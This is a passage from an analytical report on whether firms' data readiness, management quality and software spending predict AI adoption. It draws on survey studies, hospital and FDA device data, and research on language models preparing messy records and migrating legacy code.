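Nobody seems to have run the ideal test, which would grade the data of thousands of firms and check a few years later which had adopted AI. Economists have instead used rough stand-ins for data readiness from official surveys and company accounts, such as whether a firm has digital records, how much it has spent on software, and whether it uses cloud computing (storage and computing power rented over the internet). Most of the surveys record only whether a firm was using AI in a given year, not when the firm started, so "earlier" here mostly means "by 2017" or "by 2023".

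### Digital records before ChatGPT

In 2018 the Census Bureau sent its Annual Business Survey to 850,000 American firms, and 69% replied. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed about 450,000 of the replies, weighted to represent more than four million firms. They counted a firm as an AI user if it had used any of five technologies, such as machine learning or voice recognition, to produce goods or services in 2017. By that measure 5.8% of firms used AI, or 18.2% when weighted by employment.

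More than 65% of firms kept at least one type of information in digital form, and 43% bought cloud services. McElheran and colleagues compared firms of similar size and age in the same state and the same narrow industry. Firms with some digital information were 2 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms with none, and firms that bought cloud services were 5 points more likely than those that didn't.

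A two-point gap is large when so few firms use AI. If it held across the whole economy, about 6.5% of firms with digital information would have used AI, compared with about 4.5% of the rest. But the best guess for any single firm would still be that it didn't use AI, whether or not it had digital information.

Size made more difference. Firms in the largest 1% of their industry were nearly 9 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms of below-median size. Adoption also varied by industry, and not always in line with data readiness. About 12% of manufacturers used AI, compared with under 6% of firms in finance, insurance and real estate, even though the latter ranked among the most digitised in the country.

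The survey covers a single year, so it can't show which came first. A firm may have bought cloud services to run AI. The question about records was also very general. McElheran and colleagues make no claim about cause.

### Factories that already made forecasts

The Census Bureau worked with some of the same economists on a more detailed survey of factories, which about 28,500 plants answered for 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of plants used AI in some form. A preliminary paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adds that 91% had at least some digital information. Most plants therefore met the most basic data requirement for AI but did not use it.

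The team combined each plant's answers about AI into an index, then compared plants of similar size, industry and workforce education to see which traits went with a high score. Predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast things such as sales, had the strongest link. A plant one standard deviation above the average for predictive analytics scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on AI. (The standard deviation measures how far plants typically are from the average.) Plants that spent more on cloud computing also scored higher, but doubling that spending went with a rise of less than 0.01 standard deviations. Spending on a plant's own computers and servers had no clear link with AI use, and descriptive analytics, such as dashboards and summary reports, had a slightly negative one.

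Predictive analytics is probably the best sign of usable data in any of these studies. To forecast when a machine will fail, a plant must first gather and connect its past records, which is much of the work that AI requires. But the Bureau asked about predictive analytics and AI in the same year and for the same six business functions, including quality control and equipment maintenance. The link between the two may partly reflect that plants with one kind of prediction software tend to have another.

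The value of a forecast also depends on what a factory makes. A plant that produces standard bolts for stock has to predict demand well ahead, but a workshop that makes parts to order can respond to each order as it arrives and may gain little from better predictions, even if its records are excellent. Plant managers' answers fit this. Asked what held back AI, 43% cited cost, 28% the lack of a business use, and only 12% a lack of expertise. The published list of barriers has no entry for poor data. A manager whose records needed expensive cleaning might well have chosen cost, so we can't tell how much of that 43% was about data.

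A long history of records also doesn't seem to lead firms to adopt AI earlier. In the 2018 survey, the oldest firms were 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to use AI than firms younger than the median for their industry. Older factories tended to use less AI, at least in the comparison with the most controls. That fits the experience of banks and insurers, whose old systems slowed their move away from mainframes.

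### Most AI users have cloud computing, but few cloud users have AI

The clearest evidence on data infrastructure comes from Britain, where the Office for National Statistics asked firms with at least ten employees about five technologies in its survey for 2023. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen et al., 2026) links their answers to the same firms' answers from 2020. Of the firms that used AI, 93.3% also used cloud computing, but only 10.7% of cloud users used AI.

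The two percentages describe the same group of about 600 firms that used both AI and the cloud. These firms are a large share of the AI users but a small share of the cloud users.

| | Used AI | Did not report using AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cloud computing | 603 | 5,049 | 5,652 |
| Did not report using cloud computing | 43 | 1,830 | 1,873 |
| Total | 646 | 6,879 | 7,525 |

*Calculated from the counts and percentages in Coyle and colleagues.*

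Only 2.3% of the firms without cloud computing used AI, so a prediction that none of them would use it would have been right about 98% of the time. Knowing that a firm had cloud computing was much less useful, because it raised the chance of AI use only from 8.6%, the average for all the firms, to 10.7%. Three-quarters of the firms already used the cloud, so using it did little to distinguish a firm from the rest.

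The 93.3% figure also overstates how much AI depends on cloud computing, because about 75% of AI users would have had cloud computing even if the two were unrelated. Some firms may have counted an AI tool that runs on a supplier's servers as a cloud service. Using cloud computing also doesn't mean a firm has good data, since it may rent storage only for its emails.

### Management as a rival predictor

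Coyle and colleagues were mainly interested in management. They gave each firm a score from 0 to 1 based on its answers in 2020 about how it solved problems, tracked performance, set targets, and trained and promoted staff. They then checked which firms used AI in 2023. Measuring management first makes it less likely that AI improved the score. (The 2020 survey didn't ask about AI, so a few firms may already have been using it.)

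Half of the 7,525 firms said AI didn't apply to their business. The main comparison excludes them, along with firms that had only tested AI, didn't know whether they used it, or had other gaps in their data. The remaining 1,292 firms either used AI or said it was applicable but had neither tested nor used it.

The coefficient on the management score was between 0.24 and 0.27, depending on what else the model included. A firm with a perfect score of 1 would therefore be 24 to 27 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm of similar size, age, industry and region with a score of 0. Most firms' scores were much closer together, with an average of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.16. A firm that scored one standard deviation higher than a similar firm would be about 4 points more likely to use AI. Judging by the published averages, nearly a third of the firms in this comparison used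 AI, so the difference is like going from 32% to 36%.

The two groups' scores also overlap heavily. AI users averaged 0.610 and other firms 0.586. If we picked one firm from each group at random, the AI user would have the higher score only about 54% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

Management seems to matter more for trying AI than for moving from a trial to regular use. When Coyle and colleagues counted firms testing AI along with the users, the coefficient on management rose to 0.34. When they compared users only with testers, it was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps well-run firms are quicker to experiment, and something else determines whether the experiment works. Data could be part of that, but the study doesn't test it.

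Who makes decisions may also matter. Among firms with several sites, those where only headquarters decided on new products were about 6 percentage points less likely to use AI. Coyle and colleagues tentatively suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting uses for AI.

Coyle and colleagues also argue that good management matters for AI in particular. In their main comparison, the same score didn't predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and it predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI. But this contrast depends on leaving out firms that called a technology inapplicable. Over 90% of the remaining firms already used cloud computing or specialised software, so there were few non-users to compare them with. When the other firms were included, the coefficient was 0.30 for both cloud computing and specialised software and 0.21 for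 AI, so well-managed firms may simply adopt more technology of most kinds.

### Separating management from data

A firm that tracks many performance measures has to collect data on them, so a high management score may partly reflect good data. Coyle and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding a measure they call data intensity, which is the number of kinds of data analysis, from 0 to 5, that a firm uses in its decisions. These range from summary statistics to algorithmic models.

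Each additional kind of analysis was associated with about a 5 percentage point higher chance of using AI. Coyle and colleagues conclude that their management results still hold, but the full figures are more mixed.

| Part of the management score | Coefficient without data intensity | Coefficient with data intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Setting targets | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Tracking performance | 0.219 | 0.137 (no clear link) |
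| Continuous improvement | 0.096 (no clear link) | 0.062 (no clear link) |
| Employment practices | 0.083 (no clear link) | 0.039 (no clear link) |

Target-setting was the only management practice that clearly predicted AI use once the model included data intensity. A firm one standard deviation better at setting targets was about 3 percentage points more likely to use AI, compared with 5 points for a firm that used one more kind of data analysis. Taken at face value, this suggests that data and management each help predict AI use, even after accounting for the other.

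However, the paper gives two dates for when data intensity was measured. One note gives 2020, while the variable's definition and a footnote listing the possible answers both give 2023. The footnote describes a question in the 2023 survey, so 2023 is probably right. If so, firms reported their data analysis for the same year as their AI use, and overlap between the two questions could account for part of the 5 points.

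### Earlier spending on software, research and organisation

Company accounts give better evidence on timing because they show what a firm spent in a given year. Coyle and colleagues had such figures for fewer than half of their 1,292 firms. A firm that spent £100,000 more than another on software and databases in 2021 was about 0.9 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023. The link nearly vanished when they used spending from 2022 and a slightly different group of firms. A lasting effect of data infrastructure shouldn't depend so much on which year's spending is used, so this is weak evidence at best that companies with better data adopt AI earlier.

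The accounts of US public companies allow a similar test on much larger firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched these accounts to records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's centrally managed workplace product. All five researchers were OpenAI staff or paid contractors. They compared 417 companies that used the product with 11,784 that had no match.

The users were far larger, with a median of 2,934 employees against 424. Chatterji and colleagues then estimated each company's accumulated spending per employee as of 2021, well before companies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise. They did this for research and development (R&D), software recorded as an asset, and selling, general and administrative costs. Economists often use this last category, which includes management and marketing, as a rough measure of how well organised a company is.

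| Accumulated by 2021, per employee | All companies | Without technology and other high-R&D sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, general and administrative costs | 0.020 | 0.010 (no clear link) |
| R&D | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Software | 0.008 | 0.006 (no clear link) |

*Coefficients from Chatterji and colleagues, for adoption in the fiscal years 2024 and 2025.*

A coefficient of 0.008 means a company with twice as much software per employee was about half a percentage point more likely to be an OpenAI customer. The researchers used only a random sample of OpenAI's customers to protect commercial information. The coefficients can therefore be used to compare kinds of spending, but they don't give a company's true chance of being a customer.

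Software had a clear link with adoption only when the technology companies were in the sample. This weakens the case for data infrastructure, but not by much. When those companies were excluded, the software estimate fell only from 0.008 to 0.006, while the estimate for general costs fell by half. A smaller sample also makes it harder to tell a small link from none. The software figure is also a poor measure of data readiness, because a company could own expensive software and keep bad records.

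The R&D result conflicts with Coyle and colleagues' British study, in which firms that did their own R&D were about 11 percentage points less likely to use AI. Perhaps ChatGPT Enterprise appeals to a different sort of company, or R&D means something different in a British firm with 50 employees than in an American one with 3,000. A forecaster who applied a rule from one study to the other's companies would have got the relationship between R&D and AI use backwards.

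Some of the companies that Chatterji and colleagues count as non-adopters probably use AI from another supplier, so the study only measures who buys one product. It also follows customers over time, and the amount of text ChatGPT produced for organisations that had joined by June 2025 grew about fourfold by March 2026. Growth sped up in early 2026 for all of them, regardless of when they had joined. Better models or new features seem a likelier reason than better records, as with the jump in European adoption after 2023.

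### Small and large firms

Data readiness may predict adoption better among small firms than large ones. *Exploring AI adoption in manufacturing* (Heimberger, Horvat and colleagues) used a 2022 survey of 1,334 German manufacturers to measure technological readiness (including data and IT systems) and organisational readiness (including skills and openness to new ideas). Many firms had fairly high readiness, yet few used AI in production. Readiness helped predict AI use among smaller firms, but among larger firms size and industry mattered most and readiness played only a limited part.

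One explanation is that a large firm can pay to fix its data when it finds a good use for AI, while a small firm has to use the data it already has. In the threshold model, the small firm's adoption therefore depends more on its starting readiness. The German survey doesn't test this explanation, and product complexity also strongly influenced which firms used AI.

Heimberger and colleagues found a U-shaped relationship between firm size and AI use, with the lowest use among middle-sized firms. Coyle and colleagues' comparison of British firms hints at the same pattern. Firms with 10 to 19 employees made up 17.5% of AI users but only 12.9% of non-users, while firms with 20 to 99 employees were more common among non-users. By contrast, a 2026 OECD working paper cited by Coyle and colleagues found that AI was more concentrated in larger, more productive firms than earlier technologies were.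 The rule that bigger firms adopt first works across a whole economy but may fail among the small and medium-sized firms that a local forecaster cares about.

### Necessary condition, cause or sign of a well-run firm?

AI that works from a firm's own records clearly needs some digital data, and the British figures on cloud computing are consistent with this. But most firms already have some, and if 91% of factories have digital information, having it can't explain much about which of them use AI. A finer measure of readiness, such as whether a plant's maintenance records match its machines, might better separate the factories that use AI from those that don't, but none of these studies includes one.

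The evidence that better data cause firms to adopt AI is weak. Data quality is most strongly linked to AI use when both are measured in the same year, and the link is smaller or less stable when data quality is measured earlier. A better test would follow firms whose data improved for a reason unrelated to AI. For example, if a tax authority required firms in one region to switch to electronic invoices, economists could check whether those firms adopted AI for their accounts sooner than similar firms elsewhere.

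Some of the link between good data and AI adoption probably comes from good management, since firms that set clear targets and measure their results are likely to have better records and to try new tools. But management doesn't seem to explain all of it. In the factory survey, plants that used predictive analytics were more likely to use AI, even among plants with similar management practices. A plant's past productivity also didn't predict its use of AI, though we might expect it to if good management alone explained adoption. On this evidence, data readiness is necessary for some uses of AI and is partly a sign of good management. It may also speed up adoption, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

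### What a weak fit means for forecasting

Coyle and colleagues' main models explain only about 2% of the variation in which firms used AI, even though they include management, size, industry, age and region. A model that gave every firm the same chance would score 0%, and one that identified every AI user correctly would score 100%. Adding data intensity to the models for each part of the management score raises the figure from about 2% to 3–4%.

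The 2018 American survey explained more of the variation in AI adoption, mostly because it recorded industry and place in detail. Among about 75,000 startups, McElheran and colleagues could explain around 21% of the variation with little more than each firm's state, narrow industry, age and early growth. Some of that may be chance, because there were so many small categories. Adding information about owners, finance, patents and business strategy raised the figure only to 23%. A forecaster would probably learn more from a firm's exact line of business than from its answer to a general question about its data.

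When a model fits the data weakly, it is very hard to predict which individual firms will adopt AI, but the model can still help compare groups of firms. Suppose a forecaster used a model that explains 2% of the variation in AI use to rank 1,000 firms like those in the British comparison. By a rough calculation, about 44 of the top 100 firms would use AI, compared with about 20 of the bottom 100. That difference would help a software company decide where to send its sales staff, but a regulator would learn little from it about whether a particular water company would adopt AI. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers fitted the models to the same firms they describe, and forecasts for new firms are usually less accurate.

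The weak fit may also come partly from asking only whether a firm uses AI at all, which puts the two water companies in the same group. Of the measures here, only the factory index gives a plant a higher score for using AI in more parts of its work, and it also had the strongest link with data-heavy methods. That is a reason to expect data readiness to predict depth of use better than adoption, but the factory survey can't settle the question because predictive analytics and AI overlap.

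## Can better models make up for poorly prepared data?

Most of the surveys that link good data to AI use cover 2017 to 2023, when using AI often meant training a model on a company's own records. Today's models can read a scanned job sheet, match street names to pipe numbers and write a program that joins two databases. If they keep improving, the inland water company may not have to prepare its data at all, since it could wait for a model that can use the records as they are. This is the most serious objection to forecasting from data readiness, because if it is right, forecasters should go back to watching what models can do.

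### From labelled examples to written instructions

Until a few years ago, a company that wanted software to sort documents usually had to collect thousands of them, each labeled with the correct category. Training adjusted a model until its answers matched the labels. Many of these systems only counted words, so they couldn't tell "the van hit the truck" from "the truck hit the van".

A general language model has learned from an enormous amount of text before any customer uses it. The customer doesn't change the model, but gives it context, which consists of an instruction and the documents the task requires. In *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers on preparing data with language models and found a shift from training a model for each task to giving a general model better input.

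Take an insurer that wants to pay simple car claims at once, send complicated ones to an adjuster and pick out suspected fraud.

| Stage | Model trained on labelled claims | General model given instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | Thousands of past claims with consistent decisions | Written rules for sorting |
| Sorting a new claim | The claim's text | The claim's text, the customer's policy and related records |
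| Checking the results | Labelled claims kept out of the training | Labelled claims |
| Changing the categories | New labels and more training | A new instruction and a new check |

The general model needs far less historical data than a model trained to learn the insurer's habits, but it has to look up the policy and the rules each time it is used. Labelling pipelines therefore matter less than they did, and data infrastructure matters more.

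The insurer still needs claims with known answers to check the general model. If the model gets 190 of 200 such claims right, its true accuracy is probably within about three points of 95%. But if one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, those 200 would include only about two frauds, too few to show whether the model can detect fraud. Testing that would take thousands of checked claims, about as many as the insurer needed before.

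Even in 2023, doing without labels reduced accuracy only slightly on an easy task. *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers* (Troxler and Schelldorfer, 2022) used about 7,000 descriptions of car accidents, and a later update tested how well ChatGPT could count the vehicles involved without any labelled examples. ChatGPT was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a language model trained further on labelled reports and 96.0% for a simpler trained classifier. That is 19 mistakes per thousand reports for ChatGPT and 4 for the best trained model.

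Training on an insurer's own records still helped a lot on a harder task. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) used about two million vehicle warranty claims to train a small open model to predict the repair from the customer's complaint and the mechanic's diagnosis. The trained model did substantially better than commercial general-purpose models, and about 80% of its answers were nearly identical to the repair on record. The labels already existed because mechanics had typed the repair into each claim, but the researchers still needed five cleaning steps, including translating shorthand such as "r&r" and discarding claims too incomplete to use. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because a general model would lose marks for suggesting a sensible repair that differed from the one on record.

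Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, gave a language model written instructions for analyzing whole claim files, including medical records, adjusters' notes and phone transcripts. The instructions limited the model to set answers for many questions and asked it to cite its evidence. Two clinicians checked the results, which scored at least 4 out of 5 in every category. But a language model had written the test files from one master profile per case, so that dates and injuries agreed across documents. Real files often contradict themselves, so the test files were probably better prepared than most insurers' records.

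### Does access to information limit complex uses?

Written instructions only help if an organisation can supply the facts that go with them. Appel and colleagues looked for signs of this limit in the same million business exchanges they used to study price. For each task, they compared the average length of the input, including attached files, with the average length of Claude's answer. Tasks with 1% longer inputs had answers that were 0.38% longer on average, so a task with inputs twice as long as another's would typically have answers about 30% longer.

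They argue that longer answers tend to come from more complex tasks, and that customers who pay by the token have a reason to send only what a task needs. If complex tasks come with long inputs, those tasks must need a lot of information, and a company that can't gather it will struggle to use AI for them. Software teams already have their code in one place, but a sales plan for an important customer also depends on what the account managers know but never wrote down.

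Tasks with answers twice as long have inputs only about 70% longer on average, so the data don't support the strongest version of this argument, which is that complex tasks need disproportionately more context. Input length explains only 29% of the variation in answer length, so the slope depends on which length we use to predict the other. Dividing 0.294 (the share explained) by 0.382 (the unrounded slope for predicting answer length from input length) gives a slope of about 0.77 for predicting input length from answer length, which corresponds to the 70% figure.

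Length is also a rough measure of complexity. An insurer's one-line rejection of a claim may depend on forty pages of evidence. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Those figures come from Claude's chat and office products and count input as well as output, but they show that length can be a poor guide to the value of the work.

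Some of the inputs may contain little company information. Part of the sample came from the middle of longer exchanges, where the input can include all the earlier messages. The grouping into tasks may also be unreliable. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared their survey of American workers with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot conversations, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. The software that sorts conversations usually can't see the user's occupation, so it puts too many into general categories such as editing documents.

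As with the price estimate, the sample leaves out companies that decided against Claude, so it would miss any that gave up because their records were scattered. Appel and colleagues may well be right that access to information limits complex uses, but a test in which researchers control what information the model receives would provide better evidence.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) built such a test at their company, Eon. They simulated a financial-technology firm with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls, with the data spread across separate sales, support and document systems. AI agents had to search these systems to answer questions.

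When the question or a company document stated all the necessary rules, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly, provided they could write and run code. Without code, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 24 to 8. The high scores with code support the objection that better models can make up for poorly prepared data, since the models combined thousands of records from different systems without anyone first merging them into one database. But every system had a working interface, and the agents had permission to read all the data.

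The agents did much worse on eight questions that depended on a fact no document stated. One question asked what discount a customer was owed for poor service. The contract record showed zero, but on a call the account manager had promised five percentage points off for each month in which the customer reported an urgent problem, up to fifteen. There were four such months, so the cap applied and the answer was 15%. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model, was right in 18 of its 24 attempts at the eight questions, and four of the six models were right in at most 6.

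The hardest questions required choosing between similar records. In one, a customer had received several renewal offers, and the only clue to which one it signed was that just one was still valid on the signing date. All the agents together answered the two hardest questions correctly in one of 72 attempts. The strongest agents looked up less information on these two questions than on any others and never declined to answer, so a manager would have had no warning that anything was missing.

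The simulation covered one invented company, and nobody measured how well a person would do. Unlike a new employee, the agents couldn't ask a colleague which offer counted. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest writing such facts down. There may be only a handful, but someone first has to notice that they aren't written anywhere. The problem doesn't seem limited to simulations. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) reports interviews with six enterprises building similar agents. Their difficulties included scattered databases, mismatched identifiers and knowledge missing from the data.

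### Using AI to prepare the data

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) provides the best independent evidence that companies can succeed with poor data. The researchers interviewed people behind 51 AI projects that were in regular use and producing measurable value. Only 6% of the projects had started with fully ready data. In 88%, language models used previously inaccessible data, such as voice recordings and scanned documents. Where the researchers could tell how the data were organised, 59% of projects had data scattered across several systems and 16% had them in one place. Projects that connected scattered data did as well as those that centralised them.

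The study relied mostly on participants' accounts. It included only successful projects, so it can't show how many companies with poor data tried and failed. At least one failed attempt had preceded 61% of the successful projects. Still, the 6% of successful projects with fully ready data is close to the 7% of respondents in the Harvard Business Review survey who called their organisation's data completely ready. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because one concerns a single project's data and the other all of an organisation's data. If they were, full readiness would be no more common among successful projects than in general, which would make it a poor predictor of success.

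A logistics company received over 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and phone. An AI system now reads them and enters them into the accounts, and the number of staff doing this work fell from seven to two. The project took eight weeks. Before the system could work, people had to cut about 750 overlapping invoice templates down to a few hundred, and experts had to review thousands of its outputs and explain its mistakes. Accuracy reached 85%. If that means 85% of invoices, about 15,000 a year still contain an error, which the company decided was acceptable.

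A construction company automated its parts orders even though the request forms and the parts catalogue were unreliable. Software extracted each request, a language model cleaned up the text, another step searched the catalogue for the nearest match, and people handled the exceptions. The reported 30% productivity gain is a projection for the next three to five years, so it is weaker evidence than the logistics company's result.

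The cost of cleaning data this way is falling. Zhou and colleagues note that running a large model over every record can be too expensive, so developers increasingly have the model write a cleaning program or use it to teach a smaller model. Fan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepPrep* that their system prepares messy tables about as accurately as GPT-5 at a fifteenth of the running cost. But models still make up values, and a made-up value can be worse than a missing one. If a model guesses the missing pipe numbers on the inland company's job sheets, the table will score 100% for completeness, but crews will go to the wrong pipes wherever the model guessed wrong.

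### Moving old software

Some records can be understood only through the program that maintains them, as the tax agency found with its master file. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) measured how well an AI agent could replace such a program. Alves maintains shopping mall management software written in Visual Basic 6, a language that Microsoft discontinued in 2008. A Claude agent rewrote 12 of the software's features in a modern language, with one attempt at each, in 59 minutes and at a total cost of about $50.

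Alves had manually listed 331 rules and database operations in the old code, and the new code reproduced 70% of them, ranging from 92% for simple features to 47% for the most complex. Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions, even though the agent had the old code. In one feature, it dropped the step that emailed managers and held a purchase request until they approved it. In another, it left out a check for existing records, so the new program created duplicates.

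The agent did well when the rules were together in one place and badly when programmers had scattered them through the code behind input forms. A newer model, or one that got feedback after its first attempt, would probably do better. But the researchers could count the missing rules only because the engineer who maintained the system had listed them. They also kept the old database to avoid the problems of moving data, so the study doesn't show whether an agent could move the records.

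Many organisations have little documentation and few tests to help a model work with their code. *Leveraging LLMs for Automated Translation of Legacy Code* (2025) describes a system at a large Dutch financial institution with about 2.5 million lines of code and no consistent documentation or automated tests. For COBOL, a decades-old language still common in business systems, *CoSTAR* (2026) concludes that direct translation by a model is unreliable and that organisations usually need to recover the business knowledge in the code first. Most COBOL in use is confidential, so models have had little of it to learn from. Experienced COBOL programmers surveyed for *COBOL-Coder* (2026) saw language models as aids, not as replacements for developers.

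Some migrations do go quickly. A financial-technology company told Pereira and colleagues that an AI agent had moved millions of lines of its data-processing code to a new system within weeks, with engineers reviewing the changes. The company did not report how much the agent left out, so this result is hard to compare with the 70%.

### Permission and missing records

Better models do little to speed up permission to use an organization's data. An executive at a large financial institution told Pereira and colleagues that AI projects took several years to set up, because the institution had long refused to use software outside its own network and most modern AI runs in the cloud. Most of the delay came at the start, since later projects could reuse the system that removes personal details before data leave the bank. Mo and colleagues kept the insurance claims on local machines for similar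 reasons and used a small model that could run there. Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers use AI less than exposure scores predict, and suggest that privacy and compliance rules may be part of the reason.

Better models can't recover readings that nobody took, either. The methods that Zhou and colleagues review can fill a gap when the missing value can be inferred from other data, such as a postcode from an address. For a pipe without a gauge, a model could only estimate past pressure from neighbouring pipes, and if those pipes weren't leaking, the estimate would tend to miss a pressure drop caused by a leak.

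### Which parts are getting cheaper?

Models have made data preparation much cheaper where the information already exists in some form and people can easily spot mistakes. This includes transcribing scans and recordings, tidying formats, matching records that refer to the same thing, and rewriting simple old programs. Companies also need far fewer labels to build a system that sorts routine documents. In the threshold model, these improvements lower K, the cost of preparing data.

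The cost of setting up permissions and preparing the checked answers used to test a system has fallen much less. Unwritten rules are in between, since a strong model can often find one if someone mentioned it on a call. Filling gaps in the historical record costs as much as ever.

The objection therefore applies strongly to surveys that ask whether data are clean, digital or all in one place. Organisations that do badly on those questions can now catch up quickly, so the answers will probably predict adoption less well than they used to. The inland water company could scan its job sheets and have a model turn them into a usable repair history within months, but it still wouldn't have pressure readings like the coastal company's. A forecaster comparing the two would learn more by asking what each has measured, whether its staff are allowed to connect a model to those records, and whether anyone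 recorded how past repairs turned out.

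## Do sensors and labelled records lead organisations to use AI?

The surveys of firms couldn't show whether good data came before AI. In some fields it clearly did, because organisations were collecting data for other reasons years before the AI tools arrived. American hospitals, radiologists and Chinese police forces fit this pattern. Electricity companies and grain farmers also recorded a great deal, but most did much less with it.

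### Hospitals and their record vendors

In 2008, 9% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US had a basic electronic record system, in which staff could document care, place orders and look up test results. The share reached 76% by 2014 and 98% by 2018, according to the government statistics in *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). Many hospitals switched between 2011 and 2014 because of federal incentive payments, not to prepare for AI.

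*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic records in 2023, and 71% in 2024. Its definition of predictive AI is broad and includes older statistical risk scores. The share of hospitals with basic electronic records passed half between 2012 and 2014, and the share using predictive AI had passed half by 2023, so the lag was at most about 11 years. It may have been shorter, since the figures for predictive AI only begin in 2023.

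This timing fits the idea that records lead to AI. But 99% of hospitals have had a government-certified record system since 2014, so we can't tell which hospitals adopted AI from whether they have records. Their choice of vendor is more informative. In 2024, 90% of hospitals using the market leader's record system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals using any other system.

Some of that gap comes from differences between the hospitals. For example, 86% of hospitals in a multi-hospital system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the 2025 survey. After adjustment for size, ownership, location, finances and system membership, hospitals using the market leader, Epic, were still about 21 percentage points more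 likely to use predictive AI.

Epic's customers might use more AI because they have better data, or because Epic makes AI easier to switch on. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% got at least some of it from their record vendor. Generative AI helps to separate the two explanations. The most common generative tool listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which requires little from the patient's structured record. If better data were the main reason for Epic's lead, the lead should be smaller for generative AI, but it was 20 points, almost the same as for predictive AI. That suggests the supplier matters more than the quality of the records, although Epic's customers might also differ in ways the survey missed, such as the size of their IT budgets.

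The supplier also predicts depth of use. Hospitals that used AI from their record vendor reported about 2.5 more uses, out of 16 on the list, than those that didn't. (A hospital with one more supplier has one more place to get tools, so some of this is to be expected.)

Generative AI spread far too quickly for better records to explain it. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI within their record systems in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 was 61%, or 77% including tools outside the record system. Small rural hospitals with "critical access" status were about 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but no less likely to use generative AI. This is modest evidence that predictive AI depends more than generative AI on what a hospital already has.

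Hospitals' choice of uses suggests that labels matter too. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, about 92% used it to predict inpatients' risks and 67% to help with scheduling, but only about 45% used it to recommend treatments. Hospitals routinely record whether a patient deteriorated or missed an appointment, so developers can get those labels with little extra work, but no record shows how the patient would have done on a different treatment. Chang and colleagues suggest another reason, that mistakes in recommending treatment are riskier. The survey doesn't show which reason matters more.

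But hospitals don't always wait until they can check a tool's answers. Those that evaluated their predictive AI less thoroughly were more likely to be early users of generative AI.

### Radiology and pathology

Radiologists and pathologists both diagnose disease from images, but radiology became digital much earlier. Its common file format, Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM), grew out of work in the 1980s and took its modern form in 1993. Pathologists mostly kept examining glass slides under a microscope. DICOM added a format for whole scanned slides in 2010, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first authorised a slide-scanning system for routine diagnosis in 2017.

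*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts every AI device on the FDA's list through 2025.

| Period | Radiology | Pathology | All specialties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 15 | 2 | 42 |
| 2016–2019 | 118 | 0 | 190 |
| 2020–2022 | 347 | 1 | 406 |
| 2023–2025 | 614 | 6 | 792 |
| Total | 1,094 | 9 | 1,430 |

*AI devices authorised by the FDA, from Lee and Youn.*

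A forecast based on data readiness fits the difference between the specialties but not the timing of adoption. Radiology had a common format by 1993 but still had only 15 AI devices by the end of 2015. Authorisations rose sharply after deep learning made models much better at recognising images. Someone who looked only at data in 1995 could have picked the right specialty but been wrong about the date by two decades. This is consistent with the threshold model, which implies that good data lead to little adoption until models can use them.

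The gap of 1,094 to 9 probably overstates the effect of the file format. In radiology, digital scans replaced film and saved hospitals money, but a pathology laboratory still has to cut and stain tissue and mount it on glass, so scanning adds a step. Scanner makers could also add AI to equipment they already sold, and 93% of the authorisations held by large established manufacturers were in radiology. Of all the devices, 96% went through an FDA route for products similar to one already on the market, so radiology's early lead gave later developers many more products to cite.

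Lee and Youn also warn that authorisation does not mean that hospitals have adopted a device. Hospitals may never buy it, and the list counts a new version of an old product as another authorisation. The table is better evidence of what suppliers chose to build than of what hospitals use.

Radiology's share of new devices fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025. Lee and Youn think better data in other specialties, including large collections of labelled slides, may be one reason, though they didn't measure this. Pathology still had only six devices in three years.

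### How a labelling pipeline works

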